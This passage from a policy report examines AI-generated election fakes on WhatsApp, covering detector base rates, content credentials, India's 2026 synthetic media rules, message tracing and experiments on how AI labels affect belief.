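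Some safeguards would reduce this risk. The list could be public, with a published fact-check for each entry. Users could be free to switch the matching off, and researchers could inspect the app to confirm that it sent nothing back. A voluntary system seems much less dangerous than mandatory scanning. A political risk remains, because once the software is on billions of phones, a government needs only to demand a different list. A public list would also let forgers test whether an altered picture still matched.

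### What a flag should change

Even an accurate detector can be misleading if AI media is rare. Suppose 1% of the media on WhatsApp is AI-made, close to the 1.1% estimated for images in the Uttar Pradesh chats, and 60% of this AI media carries a mark that survives. Suppose also that the detector finds every surviving mark, so its recall is 60%, and that it wrongly flags 0.1% of real media, the false-alarm rate at which Gowal and colleagues compared detectors.

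Of 100,000 items, 1,000 would be AI-made and 99,000 real. The detector would flag 600 of the AI-made items and 99 of the real ones, so a flagged item would be AI-made in 600 of 699 cases, or 86%. An unflagged item would be AI-made in 400 of 99,301 cases, or 0.4%.

If only 10% of AI media carried a surviving mark, the detector would flag 100 AI items and the same 99 real ones.

| | 60% carry a surviving mark | 10% carry a surviving mark |
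|---|---|---|
| AI items flagged | 600 | 100 |
| Real items flagged | 99 | 99 |
| Chance that a flagged item is AI-made | 86% | 50% |
| Chance that an unflagged item is AI-made | 0.4% | 0.9% |

A flag is strong evidence in both cases, since it raises the chance that a clip is AI-generated from 1% to at least 50%. But when few marks survive, a recipient who treats every flag as proof will be wrong about half the time. In that case, the absence of a flag only lowers the chance from 1% to 0.9%, so people should not rely on a "No AI detected" message for reassurance.

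These results depend heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 1% instead of 0.1%, the chance that a flagged item was AI-made would fall from 86% to 38% in the first case and from 50% to 9% in the second. Dao and colleagues' findings make an error of that size plausible for at least some watermarks.

Fact-checkers start from a different position, because people send them clips that already seem suspicious. If half the clips sent to a tipline were AI-made, a flagged clip would be at least 99% likely to be AI-made, whether 60% or 10% of watermarks survived. An unflagged clip would still have a 29% chance of being AI-made if 60% survived, and a 47% chance if 10% did. A flag would therefore be useful to fact-checkers, but they would still have to examine every clip without one.

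Most flags in ordinary chats would also be of little interest. If the mix of AI content matched that of the Uttar Pradesh images, about 400 of the 600 correctly flagged items would be greetings and similar pictures, and only about 22 would be explicitly political. The 99 false alarms could include genuine political photographs, and anyone who wanted to dismiss those photographs as AI-generated could cite the flags.

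*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that watermarks may be better suited to questions about a whole information system than to proof about one item. The example shows why. Researchers with a large sample of donated messages could correct for both kinds of error:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the 10% case, the detector flags 0.199% of all items, and the formula correctly gives 1%. But if the real false-alarm rate were 0.2% and the researchers assumed 0.1%, they would get 2%, twice the true figure. They also couldn't tell from the marks how much of the AI content was deceptive.

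### Fakes without marks

The example assumes that every kind of AI media is equally likely to carry a mark. In practice, someone forging a candidate's withdrawal has more reason to avoid marks than someone making a birthday card. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make marks easy to avoid because the user controls the software. Some developers build the watermark into the model itself. Dao and colleagues describe one such method, Stable Signature, which trains the part of an image generator that produces the final picture to leave a mark. Users are then less likely to leave out the watermark by accident, but a skilled user can modify the model or choose one without a watermark.

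If forgers avoid tools that mark their output, almost no deceptive fakes might carry a mark, even when 60% of all AI media does. The absence of a flag would then be no evidence that a political video was real. Marks would still help identify fakes by careless forgers and AI jokes that people pass on without realising what they are. Some of the fakes in these elections still had a visible logo.

Filming a fake from a screen removes its credentials and can damage its watermark, though developers have designed some watermarks to survive this. If the device used to film it supports C2PA, the new video might also receive valid credentials identifying it as a camera recording. Those credentials would be accurate, but a viewer could easily mistake them for evidence that the events shown took place.

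### Witnesses with old phones

Credentials can also help people prove that footage is genuine, but few voters in these countries are likely to own equipment that adds them. IPTC's list of supporting cameras consists of professional models from companies such as Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony, plus Google's Pixel phones. Samsung adds credentials to pictures edited with AI on the Galaxy S25. A real video of ballot stuffing filmed on a cheap or old phone will therefore usually have no credentials. Old phones may also struggle to run a watermark detector on every video they receive.

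Treating missing credentials as a sign of fakery would therefore be a mistake. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials, and adds that it does not want a two-tier system. IPTC goes further and hopes that missing credentials will eventually indicate that content "might not be trustworthy". On WhatsApp, that would cast doubt on nearly every genuine video, since the app removes credentials even when a phone adds them. It would also favour well-equipped parties and broadcasters over the voters who record them.

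For some witnesses, having credentials is more dangerous than lacking them, because credentials can include the place and time of a recording and information about its creator. C2PA does not require a person's name and lets users remove some details. But World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that users cannot remove every type of information and that removed details may remain accessible in some cases. C2PA acknowledges in its own assessment of potential harms that governments could misuse the system.

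WhatsApp strips metadata, which protects such people, but sending a file as a document removes that protection. If WhatsApp started to preserve credentials, it could keep a statement that AI made a video while discarding the location and device details. The shortened record would need a new signature, because the original one covers the complete record.

IPTC recommends that news organisations remove existing credentials before publication and sign the footage themselves, including only the details they are willing to vouch for. A witness can then prove their identity privately to an editor while viewers see only the organisation's name. This requires the witness to trust the organisation to keep their identity secret, and the public to trust its judgment. The witness must also find an editor willing to sign, which could be difficult where news outlets fear the authorities.

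## AI labels in law, in WhatsApp and in experiments

Since 20 February 2026, Indian law has required companies to label realistic AI-made media and, where feasible, to embed permanent metadata in it. The amendment introducing these duties does not mention encryption, so lawyers can argue about how far they apply to private chats. WhatsApp has begun testing its own AI label, but only in public channels. Experiments suggest that labels make people less likely to believe a fake, though it may still influence viewers who have been warned.

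### From advice to law

India entered its 2024 election with general internet rules written before the boom in generative AI. These rules required platforms to remove unlawful content within 36 hours of a court order or government notice. In December 2023 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) told platforms to apply the existing rules to deepfakes, according to Inc42's *MeitY’s Advisory On Deepfakes*.

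On 1 March 2024 the ministry went further, advising companies to seek government permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indians and to label output that could serve as misinformation. Two weeks later it issued a replacement advisory that kept the labelling provision but dropped the one on permission. Neither advisory had clear legal force.

On 6 May, after two of the seven phases of voting, the Election Commission ordered parties to take down deepfakes within three hours of learning about them. The order might have covered the Congress spokesperson who kept the fake Ranveer Singh video on her X account. It did not apply to anonymous users, and a party that deleted a post could not remove the copies its followers had forwarded.

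In October 2025 the ministry proposed binding rules. It cited the use of deepfakes to spread misinformation, damage reputations, influence elections and commit fraud, according to *Proposed rules for AI generated content amid deepfake concerns* (2025), an analysis by the Indian law firm Nishith Desai Associates. The draft required a label over at least 10% of a picture, or a disclosure during the first 10% of a recording, so a ten-minute audio clip would have had to open with a minute of disclosure. The ministry dropped the 10% figure from the final version, which it published on 10 February 2026 and which took effect ten days later.

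### What the law counts as synthetic

MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) define "synthetically generated information" as audio or visual material that meets three conditions:

- Someone has artificially or algorithmically created or altered it using a computer.
- It appears to be real, authentic or true.
- It depicts a person or event in a way that people are likely to find indistinguishable from a real one.

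The definition leaves out text, routine editing that does not distort the meaning, and ordinary documents that are not forgeries. It also leaves out computer translation if nobody generates or alters a material part of the original recording.

Unlike the usual meaning of synthetic media, this definition does not require AI. The edited Amit Shah speech, a cheapfake, arguably fits because someone altered it on a computer to make it look authentic. Bangladesh's invented voters would also fit. The real footage of Mallikarjun Kharge with a false description does not, and neither would Prabowo's cartoon.

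Dubbed speeches are harder to classify. The ministry's guidance, reproduced in MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, lists translations as exempt but voice clones as covered. When a clone of a politician's voice reads his speech in a language he does not speak, the result is both a translation and a voice clone.

### Blocking, labelling and removal

The rules forbid some synthetic media outright. Companies must take "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to stop users from making or sharing unlawful kinds, including media that misrepresents a person's voice, conduct or statements in a way that is likely to deceive. Labelling the Ranveer Singh fake would therefore not have made it lawful.

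Permitted synthetic media needs a prominent visible label or, for audio, a spoken disclosure at the start. It must also, "to the extent technically feasible", carry permanent metadata with a unique identifier for the system that made or altered it. Companies must not let users remove the label, disclosure or metadata.

Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask users whether a post is synthetic before it appears, use technical measures to check the answer, and label the post if it is synthetic, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). A platform that knowingly fails to act risks losing its "safe harbour", the legal protection from liability for what its users post.

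Companies now have three hours, down from 36, to obey a court order or government notice. A separate deadline, now two hours, applies when someone complains that content impersonates them. The second deadline could matter more to a candidate, because she can complain herself without first persuading an official or a judge.

In Pakistan's election, the false Imran Khan audio appeared on X late in the evening before the vote, early enough for a three-hour deadline to expire before polls opened. But the deadline starts only when the authorities send a notice, and Khan's party had little reason to expect prompt help from a state that was raiding its members' homes.

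### Do the rules reach a family group?

In its summary *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026), the international law firm Freshfields says WhatsApp is one of the large platforms with the heavier duties. That leaves open which parts of WhatsApp the duties cover.

The duty to ask about and check synthetic content probably does not cover private messages. It applies to a platform that enables "displaying, uploading, or publishing", and a channel post clearly qualifies. A private video is also literally uploaded, because the sender's phone puts an encrypted copy on WhatsApp's server. However, the separate duty to block and label content also lists "transmission" and "sharing", and a court could infer that the ministry deliberately left those words out of the duty to ask and check. The ministry's explanation of the duty to ask and check also refers to synthetic content being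 "published".

Lawyers differ over who has to block unlawful fakes and label the rest. Hogan Lovells says this duty falls on companies that offer tools for making synthetic media, while Freshfields also includes services that could enable its "dissemination". Nishith Desai Associates read the October draft as not requiring platforms to label content made elsewhere. That draft referred only to creating and altering content, but the ministry later added publication, transmission and sharing, which makes the firm's reading harder to defend.

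The metadata requirement still makes most sense for companies that make AI tools, because WhatsApp cannot identify the system behind a video that someone generated elsewhere. On either reading, the duty should cover pictures that users create with Meta's AI assistant inside WhatsApp.

The removal deadline applies to material that a company hosts, stores or publishes. MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (2021) exclude automatic, temporary storage used to pass a message on. WhatsApp keeps encrypted media for up to 30 days, and lawyers could dispute whether that is temporary. The answer would make little practical difference, because WhatsApp would need someone in the chat to identify the file, and deleting its own copy would not remove the copies already on people's phones.

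| Duty | WhatsApp channels | Private WhatsApp messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ask users about synthetic content, check their answers and label it | Yes | Probably not |
| Block unlawful fakes and label the rest | Probably | Disputed |
| Remove content within three hours of an order | Yes | Doubtful |
| Act within two hours on a complaint of impersonation | Yes | Possibly, because the rule includes content a company has "transmitted", but only as far as practicable |

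Another change could affect encryption more. Under the 2021 rules, large platforms had to "endeavour" to find certain material automatically, including depictions of child sexual abuse and exact copies of content they had already removed. The 2026 amendment requires them to deploy appropriate measures to do so. On an encrypted service, this would seem to require software on every phone that compares messages with a list, the kind of mandatory scanning WhatsApp opposes. The EFF argued that even the softer 2021 wording was incompatible with end-to-end encryption, and likened scanning on the phone to a robot spy in the room. WhatsApp could reply that a measure that breaks its encryption is not "appropriate", but a court might disagree.

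### The government's case and its critics

The ministry sees value in some synthetic media, including for local-language content, education and people with disabilities, according to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a government information page. Labels are meant to preserve these uses, while the ban is aimed at deceptive ones.

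The shorter deadlines also make practical sense. The 2019 tipline data suggest that interest in a rumour peaks within hours, so a platform that took the full 36 hours to remove a fake would often do so after most of the damage was done.

The human rights organisation Witness accepts that India has a right to regulate synthetic media, and it welcomed the exemption for routine edits and the end of the 10% label. But in *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026), it objects that the required identifier shows which company's system made a file, not what AI changed in it. A journalist who used AI to translate an interview and a forger who invented one could end up with the same kind of mark. Witness also objects that the rules don't require companies to use a common standard such as C2PA or to sign the metadata, so one platform might be unable to read or trust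 another's marks.

Witness also thinks detection tools are too unreliable to support a legal duty. A platform that misses a fake may lose its safe harbour, but the rules set no penalty for wrongly removing a genuine video and don't require the platform to tell the user or offer an appeal. In an election, a party could exploit this to extend the liar's dividend, by reporting genuine but embarrassing footage as a deepfake to get it deleted.

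Tech Policy Press' *India bets on AI detection* reports that someone used an editing tool on an authentic photograph of a protest in Tehran, and others then used AI detection results to discredit it. A record of the edits could have shown that the scene was real.

Critics of the three-hour deadline also object to who can issue the orders. Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) describes Sahyog, a home ministry portal through which many agencies and state governments can issue takedown notices with little transparency. The 2026 amendment requires police notices to come from senior officers, but this is a limited safeguard. A platform has little time to question a notice in three hours, and the officer may answer to a politician whom the content embarrasses.

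### After the rules took effect

It is hard to judge how well the rules worked in India's 2026 state elections. A count of removed posts would not show how many fakes the platforms missed or how many genuine posts they took down.

The Indian government seems to have been dissatisfied with companies' compliance. In August it warned Meta to curb AI-generated content or face enforcement (McConvey, *India warns Meta to curb AI-generated content or face enforcement*, 2026). It had also introduced its own detection tools, Saakshya and AI Vishleshak (IANS, *India Tightens Deepfake Rules*, 2026).

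In October the ministry urged platforms to act quickly on misleading content during a wave of protests and to add labels and context, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026). At the same time, the authorities extended an order against Bitchat, a messaging app that works over Bluetooth. False videos can make a tense protest more dangerous. But a government also has the most reason to call accurate footage misleading during protests, so the critics' worry about the lack of appeals is a practical one.

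Officials acknowledge that the takedown system can do little about private chats. *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur* (Nanjappa, 2026) reports their view that they could send legal requests to YouTube, X or Instagram, but that people would forward a WhatsApp video widely before anyone acted. The officials also predicted that hostile groups would make 100 to 150 deepfakes a day before the 2027 state elections. Similar forecasts for 2024 proved far too high, although video tools are now much better.

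### Who sent it first?

The 2021 rules also require large messaging services to identify the "first originator" of a message in India if a court or an authorised official orders it. WhatsApp challenged this requirement in the Delhi High Court that May. The 2026 amendment confirms that the requirement covers synthetic media, so police investigating a deepfake could try to use it.

WhatsApp's forwarding counter would not help the police trace a message, because it does not identify anyone. The company would have to build a new system. It could attach a hidden tag that identifies the original sender and stays with the message through every forward, or store a fingerprint of every message with the identity of the first person to send it. Either way, it would have to do this for everyone's messages, since it cannot know in advance which one the police will ask about.

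The government has said that it respects privacy and would use the power only for "very serious offences", according to Law and Other Things' *Decrypting Rule 4(2)*. The rule limits orders to listed purposes, such as protecting national security or public order, and to cases where less intrusive methods would not work. Officials would start with a message they already had, so WhatsApp would not need to show them the text.

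Supporters can therefore say that tracing leaves the content encrypted. WhatsApp argued in its petition that the rule would force it to break end-to-end encryption and would violate its users' rights to privacy and free speech. Security researcher Anand Venkatanarayanan, interviewed by the Indian technology news site MediaNama (2021), also rejected the idea that a sender's tag would be a minor change. Much of the disagreement is about what encryption should protect. A tag might be acceptable if encryption should protect only the words, but not if people should also be able to speak privately without leaving a record that ties them to those words.

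Tracing would also be less useful against election fakes than it sounds. A forger could post a video on X and leave someone else to bring it to WhatsApp. Anyone who saves a clip and sends it as a new file may start a new chain. If a message comes from abroad, the rule treats the first person to send it within India as the originator, so the police might identify someone who believed the fake rather than the person who made it.

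Ordinary police work can sometimes find a clip's route without tracing, as officers said they had done with the edited Amit Shah speech.

WhatsApp's case apparently remained undecided in April 2026, when Amnesty International (2026) criticised the government for amending the rules again while courts were still considering earlier versions. In July the ministry opposed WhatsApp's plan for usernames, partly because usernames could complicate investigations, and was planning common rules for all messaging apps, according to *MeitY plans common rules for messaging apps as it opposes WhatsApp usernames* (Gupta, 2026).

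### A label for channels only

In August 2026 WhatsApp began giving some beta testers a label for AI content in channels. According to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out AI content label for channels on Android*, an administrator holds down a post and chooses "Add AI content label", and every follower then sees the words "AI content" in the corner of the message. The administrator cannot remove the label afterwards, so a party cannot add it to satisfy a regulator and delete it later.

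The system relies mostly on administrators' honesty, though WhatsApp may also automatically detect and label AI content. It is uncertain how often that would work, since Instagram, which has the same owner, labelled few AI posts in Indicator's March audit.

WhatsApp channel administrators in some countries see a notice that the law requires them to label AI content. WhatsApp had not said which countries, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp launches AI content label for channels on iOS*. India is an obvious candidate, but the European Union also has transparency rules for AI. The label had reached some testers on Android and iPhones, and possibly a few ordinary users. It is unclear how much further it has spread since.

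WhatsApp's definition is broader than India's. It covers any media "made or edited using AI tools", even if the edit was minor or nobody could mistake the result for reality. A channel that follows the instructions would put the same label on a cartoon, a photograph with AI-adjusted lighting and a speech in a cloned voice. Followers who see the label mostly on harmless pictures may stop noticing it.

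WABetaInfo reports the label only for channels, not for private chats. It does not report whether the label stays on a post that a follower forwards to a family group. If the label is lost, the people most likely to see it would be those who follow the channel and already know who runs it.

### What labels do to belief

Most of the experiments on labels come from the United States and Britain. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), by Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues, reports two experiments in which 7,579 Americans saw misleading AI-generated images. Some labels described how the image was made, while others warned that it could mislead. All the labels reduced belief in the claims the images supported, but those that mentioned only AI did little to change how likely people said they were to engage with the post. That is a serious limitation on WhatsApp, where a fake spreads only if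 people forward it.

An AI label can also lower belief in things that are true. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain for *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, published in 2024. The label lowered people's ratings of a headline's accuracy and their willingness to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether AI or a human had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. If the same holds for video, a label would reduce the credibility of a candidate's accurate dubbed speech at least as much as that of a forgery.

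Labels also do not necessarily stop a fake from influencing the people who notice them. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, using a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. They warned some participants beforehand that the video was fake. Most participants still relied on it when answering questions about the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning.

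The researchers could not rule out that their framing of the task encouraged this, since participants who are shown a confession and then asked about guilt may assume they are supposed to use it. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that a label would have made the recording of Surya Paloh scolding Anies harmless. A viewer could accept that the conversation never happened and still come away thinking Anies is a weak candidate. A fake withdrawal may be easier to undo, since a supporter who learns that the candidate is still running no longer has that reason to stay at home.

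### The fakes without a label

When some fakes carry a warning, people may assume that the rest are genuine. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues called this the "implied truth effect" in a 2020 paper of that name. In one of their experiments, 1,568 Americans said which headlines they would consider sharing. They chose 29.8% of the false headlines when none carried a warning. When the researchers stamped "FALSE" on some of the false headlines, participants chose 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the false ones without a stamp.

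These figures give a rough idea of how many fakes a warning system needs to catch. If it stamps a share *s* of them, people would share this proportion overall:

16.1% × *s* + 36.2% × (1 − *s*)

This equals the original 29.8% when *s* is about 0.32. A system that caught fewer than a third of fakes could therefore increase the total amount of false material people shared. The estimate assumes that unstamped headlines gain the same credibility however rare the stamps are, but the gain would probably shrink as stamps became rarer. AI labels are also milder than the word "FALSE". Still, Instagram's rate in the Indicator audit was 15 in 105, well below a third.

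The implied truth effect disappeared when the researchers also labelled true headlines as true, because a missing label no longer suggested that someone had checked the story. The equivalent on WhatsApp would be a label on genuine recordings, but the app's compression usually destroys the credentials that such a label could rely on.

### When a relative forwards the clip

A family group differs from these experiments in ways that mostly make labels less useful. The clip comes from someone the viewer knows, perhaps with a comment vouching for it, and nobody has asked the viewer to judge its accuracy. A voice note has no picture on which to print a label, and anyone can cut off the spoken disclosure that India requires at the start of the recording.

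Members of a group can also warn each other that a post is fake, without a detector, a watermark or WhatsApp's permission. Sumitra Badrinathan and Simon Chauchard, who later worked on the Uttar Pradesh study, tested such corrections in an online experiment with about 5,100 people in India, reported in *"I Don't Think That's True, Bro!"* (2023). Corrections from other users substantially reduced belief in false claims, including some tied to religious or political identity. Citing a source usually added little. The experiment tested ordinary misinformation, not deepfakes.

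Few cousins seem to do it, however, judging by how rare corrections were in the Jharkhand village's groups.
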